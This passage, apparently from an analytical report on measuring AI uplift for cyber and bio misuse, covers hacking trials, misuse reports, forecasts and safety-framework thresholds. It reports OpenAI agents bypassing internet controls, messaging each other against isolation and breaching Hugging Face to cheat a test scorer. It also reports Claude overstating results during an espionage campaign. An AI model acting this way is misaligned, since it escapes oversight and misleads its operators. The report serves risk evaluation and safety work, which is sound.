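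This is much more informative than an ordinary test of a model alone, because RAND had already measured how well people did on the same tasks. The model also did nearly all the work here, whereas in laboratory work someone still has to carry out its advice. A novice who could install the tool and type similar instructions would therefore probably go from almost no chance of success to a good one.

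The title's reference to novices is still an inference, since the people who ran Claude Code were researchers. A trial would have to show that novices can set it up and recognise when it is stuck. Solving a challenge once also doesn't establish a success rate. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another had left behind, so at least one of the times and costs isn't for solving a challenge from scratch.

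Often no one has measured how people perform on the same task. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated company network on its own, and specialists estimate that a person would need 20 hours to do the same. The result shows that the model can carry out a long series of steps in that network, and the estimate roughly indicates how much skilled work it did. But the estimate doesn't include a success rate for specialists, who might finish in that time, or for beginners, who might never finish, so it can't be used to calculate an uplift ratio for either group.

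The UK AI Security Institute tracks progress by how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human expert. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that a model's "time horizon" is the length of the longest tasks on which it succeeds 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate.

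If every estimate of the human hours is twice the true time, the horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. If the estimates are more inflated for long tasks than for short ones, progress looks faster than it is. For example, if the true hours grow only 1.7 times with each doubling of the estimated hours, the true horizon doubles about every six months instead of every 4.7. Timing a few experts on some of the longest tasks would help to check this.

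Human hours also don't account for defenders. A practice network usually does nothing to stop an intruder, while a real company may notice the intruder and shut them out. Defenders can use AI too. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) found that AI helped people raise fewer false alarms about scam emails and miss fewer network intrusions, though the two tasks had only 58 participants in total. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders. This would make the tests more realistic but also more expensive, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

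## Misuse reports and incidents

Hacking trials rely on volunteers and on practice networks that rarely have active defences. Reports of real misuse cover people who meant harm and faced working defences, sometimes for months. But these reports have no control group, because nobody ran the same attack without AI.

An incident can prove that something is possible, for example that a person can break into a company with a model's help. It doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, or whether this person would have got in without the model. Investigators observe one value of Y(1), the outcome with AI, but have to infer Y(0), the outcome without it.

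That argument is easy when someone who has never programmed produces working malicious software in an afternoon, because Y(0) was almost certainly failure. It is much harder when the attackers were already skilled, as they were in the best-known case.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which ranged from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. In an accompanying blog post, it estimated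 that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

Outside researchers questioned how much the AI had done alone, and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes a split among specialists. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, independent researchers had found agents relatively ineffective at automating attacks. Their experience doesn't refute Anthropic's account, since a well-funded group may get more out of a model than researchers do. But the 80 to 90% is an estimate by Anthropic, which could see only what the group did with Claude. If the group also used other tools or models, Claude's true share was lower.

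Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything.

### What the group could have done without Claude

Claude's share of the work doesn't measure uplift, because people might have achieved the same result without Claude.

The figure is a poor measure even of the labour saved. If everything Claude did replaced an equal amount of human work, the same staff could handle five to ten times as many targets. But some of Claude's work was inventing false results, which no human team would have spent time on, and ordinary scripts could have done some of the rest.

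Anthropic also pointed out that, at the attack's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. (The blog post originally claimed thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.) However, hackers without language models also use software that works much faster than people, such as the network scanners and password crackers this group used. The speed is good evidence that the group automated its attack, but the right comparison is with a skilled team running conventional software.

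To estimate how the group would have done without Claude, an investigator would need to know:

- how many organisations it attacked in earlier campaigns, and how many it got into;
- how many people worked on this campaign and for how long, including work that Anthropic couldn't see;
- which other tools it would have used, including other AI models;
- whether ordinary tools would have found the weaknesses that Claude found.

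Without this information, very different effects fit the same facts. Suppose the group attacked 30 organisations with Claude and got into five. Here are three invented possibilities for what it would have done otherwise:

| Organisations attacked without Claude | Intrusions without Claude | Uplift ratio per target | Extra intrusions due to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 5.0 | 4 |
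| 8 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 |

In the last row, Claude makes each attack less likely to succeed, but the group attacks so many more organisations that it still gets into more of them.

Anthropic concluded that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had fallen substantially and that less experienced groups might now be able to carry them out. GTG-1002 is weak evidence for the second claim, because the group was well resourced. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides better evidence from a later case, in which a lone French-speaking activist used Claude in spring 2026 to target European political parties, media and related organisations. The activist got into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. A talented hacker might have managed some of this without Claude, but probably not all of it.

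### Attacks that nobody intended

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it during tests of their hacking abilities. The models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a warning that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

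METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

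The counterfactual for the Hugging Face incident is the same period without the agents, in which this attack would not have happened. No user was trying to break in, so there is nobody whose success with and without a model could be compared. Someone else might have exploited the same weaknesses, but probably not in the same few days. Causation is therefore much easier to establish than it was for GTG-1002, and practically all of the damage counts as added by the agents.

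Estimating how often such incidents happen is the hard part. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but neither these events nor the 700 agents are independent observations. The agents shared discoveries and passed on goals, so this is closer to one incident than to 700. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few per cent took part. That share could easily have been zero if the agents hadn't found a way to communicate.

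To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many similar tests developers have run and how many went wrong. An Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Used Fake Identities, Malware In Rogue Attack On GitHub Project* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found 19 unexpected security incidents while testing seven models in late July. This count is more useful than a single dramatic case because it comes from a defined set of tests, but researchers would still need the number of test runs to calculate a rate.

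The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was not designed to measure how common such behaviour is. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the period around the attack, which excluded earlier incidents in training. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Neither limitation casts much doubt on whether the attack happened.

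The incident shows that a safety standard based only on assisted users is incomplete, because a developer could run a flawless trial with novices, find no uplift and still miss this risk. Tests of the model alone are more direct evidence here, because the harm doesn't depend on a user's skill. Besides capability, those tests have to cover whether the model would attack unasked and whether its containment would hold, since the danger also depends on both.

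Experiments are much easier to run on AI agents than on people. A developer can run thousands of copies of an agent in a sealed simulation and change one condition at random. Judging from OpenAI's data, one condition to start with is whether agents have an explicit option to stop. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Agents may cheat more when they are stuck, or they may spend longer on hard tasks and have more time to find the message board. Giving a random half of the agents the option to stop would help to show whether being unable to give up makes them cheat.

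### What misuse reports count

Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have caused without it, which is the right comparison. But its evidence about what would have happened without AI is mostly the investigators' judgement rather than a measured baseline. For example, they judged that a campaign run by one person would have needed a team a year earlier. The investigators know a lot about hacking and may well be right.

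The number of cases in such a report is roughly

misuse attempts × share detected × share published,

and a change in any of the three changes the total. If 1,000 people misuse a model each year and the developer improves its detection rate from 10% to 20%, it will find 200 cases instead of 100, although misuse hasn't changed. This is a realistic worry, since developers tend to improve detection after a serious case, as Anthropic did after GTG-1002.

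Anthropic warns that it chose to publish the most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse, so they can't be used to calculate what share of attackers rely on autonomous agents. Careful attackers are also underrepresented because they are harder to catch. For example, the activist who targeted political parties used stolen access keys, which made the activity look like that of the keys' real owners.

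Early detection also makes the harm hard to judge. One commercial propaganda network published at least 8,913 articles across about 70 fake news sites, but most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. Perhaps few people wanted to read them, or Anthropic removed the account before the network could find an audience. A developer sees an operation while someone is building it and has to rely on outside research to learn what happened next.

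Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and says the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful tasks. The safeguards may explain this, but it may also be that fewer attackers had access to these models or that those who did were better at hiding.

A misuse report would be more informative with a denominator. Dividing the number of detected cases by the number of active users would show how common detected misuse is among customers. Dividing the number of intrusions that involved AI by the number of all intrusions would show how often victims face attackers who use AI. That share would not measure uplift, since every intruder might eventually use AI just because everyone does, without any increase in the number of intrusions.

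Government crime statistics include the frauds that people report to the police, but victims usually can't tell whether the fraudster used a language model. Developers can see the AI use but not the total amount of crime. Matching the two sets of records would therefore be more useful than a longer list of cases from either source.

Despite these faults, misuse reports provide a record of what real attackers do with a model, which no trial can offer. Anthropic found that none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. AI had mainly replaced labour, which suggests that trials should measure time and cost as well as success. Anthropic also found that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions, so how much a model does by itself is a poor measure of the harm an attack causes.

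### Better comparisons without a trial

Natural experiments provide a control group without a trial by using differences in access that arose for reasons unrelated to the outcome. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers make too little use of staggered releases, in which a company gives a product to some users or regions first because it can't serve everyone at once. People still waiting can be the control group.

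Suppose a company releases a model in one country in March and in a similar country in September, because it is short of computing capacity. By summer, reported frauds per 100,000 people have risen from 50 to 65 a month in the first country and from 48 to 57 in the second. Since frauds rose by 9 in the second country without the model, a better estimate of the model's effect in the first is 6 extra frauds, rather than the 15 given by a before-and-after comparison. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the model, reported frauds would have risen by the same amount in both countries.

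The method is harder to apply to misuse. A fraudster in one country can target people in the other, so researchers would have to group frauds by where the offender was, which they often don't know. People can also get around regional limits on access. Anthropic found propagandists using foreign phone numbers and software to hide their location. If half the offenders in the second country got the model early, the measured effect would shrink by about half.

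A new model may also help defenders notice more attacks. If 1,000 intrusions happen each month and the share that defenders detect rises from 20% to 30%, the recorded number rises from 200 to 300 even though the actual number hasn't changed. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by counting outcomes that are hard to overlook, such as money missing from bank accounts.

Investigators could also check whether a criminal group's attacks decline after a developer bans the group. If the group keeps up its attacks using another company's model, the first model was easy to replace, although AI as a whole may still be helping the group a lot. Investigators would need to compare the group with similar ones that the developer hasn't yet banned, because developers are most likely to notice a group at its busiest, and activity often falls after a peak even without a ban.

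### When no attacks happen

These methods don't work for biological attacks because there are too few to compare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put the number in all of history at fewer than a couple of dozen, and contrasted this with the huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks.

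People sometimes argue that AI can't be adding much biological risk, since chatbots have been around for years and no AI-enabled attack has happened. To see how weak this evidence is, suppose that attacks happened about once every five years before AI, independently of one another:

| Effect of AI on the rate of attacks | Chance of no attacks in three years |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Doubles it | 30% |
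| Makes it five times as high | 5% |

Three years without an incident would be good evidence against a fivefold increase, but only weak evidence against a doubling. Someone who had thought a doubling and no change equally likely should still put the chance of a doubling at about 35%. By contrast, there are thousands of cyberattacks a year, so a doubling would be hard to miss, though its cause might still be unclear.

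Quiet years are even weaker evidence if attackers need time to learn about new models and prepare, because the record then mostly reflects older models. Some events also go unnoticed for a while. OpenAI's agents were already communicating without permission in May 2026, and a team at the company saw some of this late that month, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. A list of known incidents compiled in June would have left out the agents' communication.

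The United States alone trains nearly 10,000 people to PhD level in biology and biomedicine every year, and hardly any of them attack anyone. As Batalis pointed out, having the skills doesn't mean wanting to use them. This is reassuring about people who already have the skills, but AI might matter most to people who want to cause harm and lack the skills, and nobody knows how many such people there are.

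Attempts that went partly wrong can be more informative than years without incidents, because investigators can see what held the attackers back. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the cult hadn't worked out where and how to release the gas. That was a chemical attack, but it suggests that planning and logistics can hold attackers back even after they have made a weapon. Laboratory trials don't measure whether AI would help with either.

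## Forecasts, and the step from effect size to risk

A trial measures how much AI changes people's success at a task. To get from there to a risk, an analyst also needs to know how many people try to cause the harm, how likely each of them is to get through every stage, and how bad the result is if they do. The simplest way to combine these is to multiply them:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from each success.

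Suppose five people a year attempt some kind of attack, and AI doubles their chance of success:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Extra successes expected per year | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.0005 | One every 2,000 years |
| 5% | 10% | 0.25 | One every four years |

The uplift ratio is 2 in both rows, but the second row adds 500 times as many successes. Differences in the harm from each success can reverse that order. If each success killed a million people in the first row and ten in the second, the first row would add 500 expected deaths a year and the second 2.5.

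### Combining steps

An attack takes several steps, so its chance of success is also the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the earlier ones were passed. Modest gains can therefore compound. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five independent steps, it multiplies the overall chance by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4.

The errors compound too. Hong and colleagues gave an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical laboratory task. If the same ratio applied at all five steps, the combined ratio could be from 0.2 to 123.

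A gain on one step may also do little to raise overall success. Suppose 90% of people pass the first of two steps and 1% of those pass the second, so 0.9% succeed overall. A model that raises the first step's pass rate to 100% increases overall success to only 1.0%, because 99% of people still fail the second step. Doubling the second step's pass rate instead would increase overall success to 1.8%.

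The assumption of independence is doubtful because people who do well at one step tend to do well at the next. Suppose a tenth of people are skilled and pass each of five steps 90% of the time, while everyone else passes each step 10% of the time. Researchers who tested the steps separately would find an average pass rate of 18%. Raising that to the fifth power gives an overall success rate of 0.02%, but the true rate is 5.9%, because the skilled people pass all five steps 59% of the time.

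If AI doubles the pass rate of the unskilled people to 20% and does nothing for the skilled ones, the average pass rate rises to 27%, 1.5 times as high. Compounding that increase over five steps would predict that about 7.6 times as many people finish all five (1.5⁵), but the share who do rises only from 5.91% to 5.93%. Something similar may have happened in the laboratory trial, where the group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps but not at finishing the core tasks.

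Multiplying the average gains can also underestimate AI's effect. If AI raises the skilled people's pass rate from 50% to 70% and leaves the others at 10%, this method gives a ratio of about 1.9, but the true ratio is 5.4. Researchers can avoid both errors by having the same people attempt the whole sequence, but that takes longer, and few may finish.

### Filling in the other terms

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked through the product for one scenario, in which a person acting alone or a very small group engineers a virus that causes an epidemic. The model multiplies six terms:

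- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money;
- the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory;
- the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles outside it;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that a release causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths;
- the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

Righetti filled these in from education statistics, records of past plots, comparisons with other rare crimes, and surveys and interviews of experts. The report then considers a hypothetical AI system that enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make the virus within three months, and also helps them write an attack plan that a panel of judges rates satisfactory:

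| | Without such a system | With it, before new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold and the risk rises sevenfold. The ranges are 90% intervals from simulations, and the two ranges for the chance of an epidemic overlap between 0.15% and 1.4%.

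The number of attempts is one of the hardest terms to estimate. For one toxin, public records show about eight incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year probably intend to use it, which is over 30 times as many. An error of that size in the number of attempts would throw off the risk estimate by the same factor.

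The harm term depends heavily on the worst outcomes. Most of the sources Righetti compared put the average epidemic at 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people cuts that average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

The terms also affect one another. Someone who can make a virus is probably more capable than most people, so they are more likely to overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory. Righetti therefore raised the success rate for that stage above the 20% that seemed right for novices in general. But the report gives the adjusted rate for people with bachelor's degrees as 26%, 33% and 50% in different places, and using 50% instead of 26% could by itself almost double their share of the risk.

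Ability may also affect willingness, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work. In Righetti's model, if 10% of people with science or engineering degrees could make the virus, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one in a million of them were willing to try each year, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. If both changes happened together, expected deaths would exceed 100,000. A trial with volunteers can measure the change in ability but not the change in willingness.

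### Novices or people with training?

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. A virologist with AI is surely more likely to succeed than a novice with AI, but this doesn't show that AI adds more danger among sophisticated actors. The danger AI adds in each group depends on how many people try and how many percentage points AI adds to their success rate.

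The attempts in this table are Righetti's number of people multiplied by the estimated share who would try in a year:

| Group | People | Attempts per year | Laboratory success without AI | Extra successes per year from one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 0.045 | 20% | 0.00045 |
| People with science or engineering degrees | 20 million | 0.6 | 1% | 0.006 |
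| Others | 200 million | 2 | 0.1% | 0.02 |

Raising the laboratory success rate by one percentage point adds 13 times as many successes among people with bachelor's degrees as among PhDs. PhDs are about twice as likely to get past the later obstacles, so the same increase adds about 6.5 times as much risk among people with bachelor's degrees as among PhDs. On these numbers, an AI system that raised PhDs' success rate by 20 points would add about as much risk as one that raised the rate for people with bachelor's degrees by 3 points. The 2025 laboratory trial was far too small to detect a 3-point gain.

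So the experts may be right about the present and wrong about the effect of future models. In Righetti's baseline, PhDs make up less than 0.1% of the people but account for about 70% of the yearly chance of an attack. Applying the report's assumptions about the hypothetical AI system to each group reduces the PhDs' share of the risk to less than 20%.

That shift depends partly on a guess, because Righetti also assumed that the system would double the willingness of people without PhDs to try. By this rough arithmetic, the groups' combined risk rises about eightfold with that assumption and four to five times without it. The comparison also treats every successful attack as equally harmful. If trained people could cause worse epidemics, AI that helped them would matter more than the table suggests.

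Would-be attackers also differ in how long they persist. Righetti estimated that about half give up each time the required effort doubles. By that estimate, of those who put in a month, about a third would last three months and 8% would last a year. In an expert survey, the median estimate of a science or engineering graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months of work and 7% after a year. Most of the expected successes therefore come from the few who keep going for at least a year.

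An AI system that let people reach the one-year success rate in three months would raise the overall success rate from about 1% to 2.2%, even if it did not help people already willing to spend a year.

### Asking experts for the risk directly

Another approach is to ask people for the final probability instead of estimating each term separately. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). More than half of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and how this would change if language models reached certain levels of capability.

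These are the median experts' answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the organisation that ran the survey:

| Condition | Chance of such an epidemic in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
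| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), a requirement to keep the weights of the most capable models private, and a legal duty for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. This is some reason to think that even a large uplift need not lead to a large increase in harm. However, the estimate doesn't cover models whose weights are already public.

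Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, before the study came out. The forecast of a 1.5% annual risk was conditional on AI matching the virologists, but o3's result doesn't establish that the risk is now that high. Someone who expects a model to pass the test in the 2030s may picture one that is also much better at everything else. Passing would then be a sign of danger rather than its cause, and a model that passes early might be less dangerous than the one they pictured.

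The answers are also hard to reconcile. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus seems far more dangerous than doing well on a set of questions, yet the experts' median risk estimate for it was slightly lower. Perhaps they thought that a model as good as the virologists would help trained people more. They may also have had trouble distinguishing between scenarios that all sounded alarming, in which case the individual figures deserve less weight than the general view that more capable models mean more risk.

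### Forecasting the laboratory trial

The 2025 laboratory trial gave forecasters a question with an answer. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would finish all three core tasks. The last two columns are calculated from the medians:

| | Internet only | With models | Difference | Uplift ratio |
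|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

Superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. But the virologists came closest on the uplift ratio, so the data don't clearly show that general forecasting skill is more useful than knowledge of the subject. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

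Chance can explain why the internet-only group did worse than forecast. If the true success rate had been 12%, there would have been about a one in ten chance that five or fewer of the 76 people finished. The shortfall among people with models is too large for chance to explain. At a true rate of 27%, the probability that four or fewer of the 77 would finish is less than one in a million, and even at the superforecasters' 16% it is below 1%.

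The same kinds of expert had thus underestimated how quickly models would come to do well on tests and overestimated how much the models would help people in a laboratory. These mistakes would partly cancel in a forecast of the risk, but nobody should rely on that.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 did not change it.

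Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the results of a future trial would change the risk. The median forecast was 0.7% if 25% of people with models and 5% of people without them finished the tasks, and 1.3% if half of those with models did. The forecasters expected a fivefold increase in success to roughly double the risk, and a tenfold increase to roughly quadruple it. Those answers are consistent with about a third of the baseline risk coming from people like the trial's participants and the rest staying the same. That is plausible, because the definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents, which novices with chatbots would hardly affect.

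### How far to trust the forecasts

Nobody can check these probabilities against events any time soon, because ten years without such an epidemic would be likely whether the true risk is 0.3% a year (a 97% chance) or 1.5% (86%). Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve often enough to score, and their skill may not carry over to events this rare.

The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, which is 200 times as high. Eleven reviewers of Righetti's model gave their own ranges for each term, and some of those ranges did not overlap. Their median for the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's estimates, but they had read a draft that included those estimates.

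Different types of forecaster have disagreed before. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did, according to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The exception was natural pathogens, where the superforecasters' median was 1% and the specialists' was 0.85%.

The main sources are less independent than they look. Righetti helped lead the laboratory trial, co-wrote the 2025 survey and used its answers in the risk model. Forecasters lowered their estimates because of the trial's results, so citing the trial and the lowered forecasts as two separate reassurances counts the trial twice.

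The trial is still a much better starting point for forecasts than guesswork. As METR (2026) notes, a later finding that AI adds, say, 15 percentage points will now be easier to interpret.

But forecasters may have adjusted their predictions too far toward the one result they have. After seeing it, they predicted that 7% of people with models would finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of the 2026 predictions lay between 6% and 7.5%. In another group of 77, the result would fall in that range only if exactly five people succeeded. Even if the true rate were 7%, that would happen less than one time in five.

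## How developers and governments decide that the evidence is enough

Forecasters disagree by a factor of 200 about the risk of a human-caused epidemic. A developer with a finished model has to decide whether to add safeguards before that disagreement is resolved, and a government has to decide whether to require them. The size of an effect and the uncertainty around it are scientific questions, but the decision to act also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Two people can therefore interpret a trial the same way and still disagree about safeguards.

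### A rule for acting under uncertainty

Let p be the probability that a model poses the risk in question, M the cost of missing that risk, and R the cost of restricting a harmless model. Acting is the better bet when

p × M > (1 − p) × R,

which is the same as saying that p is greater than R ÷ (R + M). If a miss costs 20 times as much as a needless restriction, the developer should act whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%.

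| Cost of a miss, relative to a needless restriction | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 20 times | 5% |
| 100 times | 1% |

The 2025 laboratory trial shows how a decision can depend on how bad each kind of error would be. It estimated that AI multiplied novices' success on a typical laboratory task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 14% chance that AI at least doubled their success. Suppose a doubling is the smallest effect that would justify safeguards. Someone who thinks missing such an effect is 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards should then act on this result, while someone who thinks it is four times as bad should not, even though both accept the data.

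M is the loss that acting would have prevented, which may be less than the total harm. If the safeguards stop only half the attacks, the 5% threshold rises to almost 10%.

A developer that restricts a model still has reason to keep testing it. If p is 10% and a miss causes a loss of 20 units, the expected loss is 2 units from doing nothing and 0.9 from restricting the model, so the developer should restrict it. A trial that settled the question would be worth up to 0.9 units, because it could let the developer lift a restriction that is probably needless.

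### Who should have to prove their case?

People rarely state their costs this openly. They argue about who has the burden of proof.

Kapoor and colleagues argue for demanding evidence of marginal risk. They considered the research available in 2024 too thin to show how much risk open models added, and restricting the models without that evidence could sacrifice their benefits without making anyone safer. Anyone who has a model's weights can adapt it to a neglected language, or run it on medical records without sending the records to another company. Scientists can keep a fixed version so that others can repeat their experiments, whereas companies retire closed models, and the filters on closed models block some legitimate research. Open models also give more people a say in how AI behaves.

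*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, argues for precaution. AI developers may not be able to learn from accidents as other industries did, it argues, because some of the harms could be global or irreversible. Capabilities can also improve quickly and unpredictably, perhaps before safeguards exist. A model might conceal what it can do during a test, and competition rewards companies for moving fast. The paper therefore recommends thresholds with safety margins and a commitment to pause if the safeguards aren't ready.

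Part of this disagreement is about facts, such as how suddenly dangerous capabilities appear and how much attackers can already do with older tools. Better studies could narrow that part. The rest is about how much weight to give different harms. Kapoor and colleagues emphasize the loss of research and competition, while SaferAI's researchers emphasize the risk of an irreversible catastrophe. Releasing a model's weights increases both the possible benefits and the possible harms because the release is permanent. Scientists can repeat experiments on the same model, but the developer cannot withdraw it if it proves dangerous.

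Most trials so far have been too small to demonstrate either danger or safety, so whoever has the burden of proof will usually fail to meet it. The burden also affects who funds better evidence, because a company has a reason to pay for a large trial if it must show that its model is safe, but not if it can wait for critics to prove danger.

It would be more sensible to ask for different amounts of evidence for different measures. A filter on a hosted model costs fairly little, and the developer can remove it next month. Permanently withholding a model's weights costs far more. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a needless filter but only four times as much as needlessly withholding the weights, a 10% probability of danger justifies the filter alone. (The second ratio may be too low for a very capable model, because a miss would also be permanent.)

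### Thresholds without numbers

To apply the rule, a company would have to say what effect it is worried about and how probable that effect must be. The safety frameworks mostly use adjectives. These are the chemical and biological thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*:

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Wording | Compared with |
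|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known kinds of weapon | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "significantly help" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new kinds of weapon | A well-resourced team | "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, known threats | Novices with a basic relevant background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
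| OpenAI, new threats | Experts | "can enable" | Not stated |

OpenAI's wording for novices is the clearest about the baseline, which is 2021. That was before ChatGPT, so the comparison counts the help people get from all chatbots released since, though researchers today can only approximate the baseline with an internet-only group. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quoted the same wording from the company's April 2025 framework and found it unclear which capability the wording described.

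Neither "significantly" nor "meaningful" comes with a number. "Significantly" is especially unfortunate, because readers may take it in the statistical sense.

SaferAI's December 2025 assessment scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on numerical risk thresholds, often because they used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful. Some companies did put numbers on the harm. For example, xAI's framework at the time referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But no company stated how probable such a harm would have to be before the risk became unacceptable, so nobody can check a decision against the threshold.

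Companies have been more willing to give numbers for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of progress, and OpenAI's 2025 framework specified a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Amazon defined "material" uplift in a trial as 10% of the scale, which shows that companies can set a number for trials too, although Amazon's rule was too hard to trigger.

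A fair argument against putting one number in a policy is that the right number depends on the task and its baseline, and tests go out of date. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI sets some passing scores in advance, but treats them as a prompt for further investigation before it makes what it calls a holistic judgement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes of Anthropic's version of this flexibility that "the central principle is trust".

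A company could keep most of its flexibility and still be accountable. Before each trial, it could publish the smallest effect of concern for that task and what it will do if the trial's confidence interval includes that effect.

### Three decisions

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that month, committed the company not to deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". The policy used what Anthropic calls if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability.

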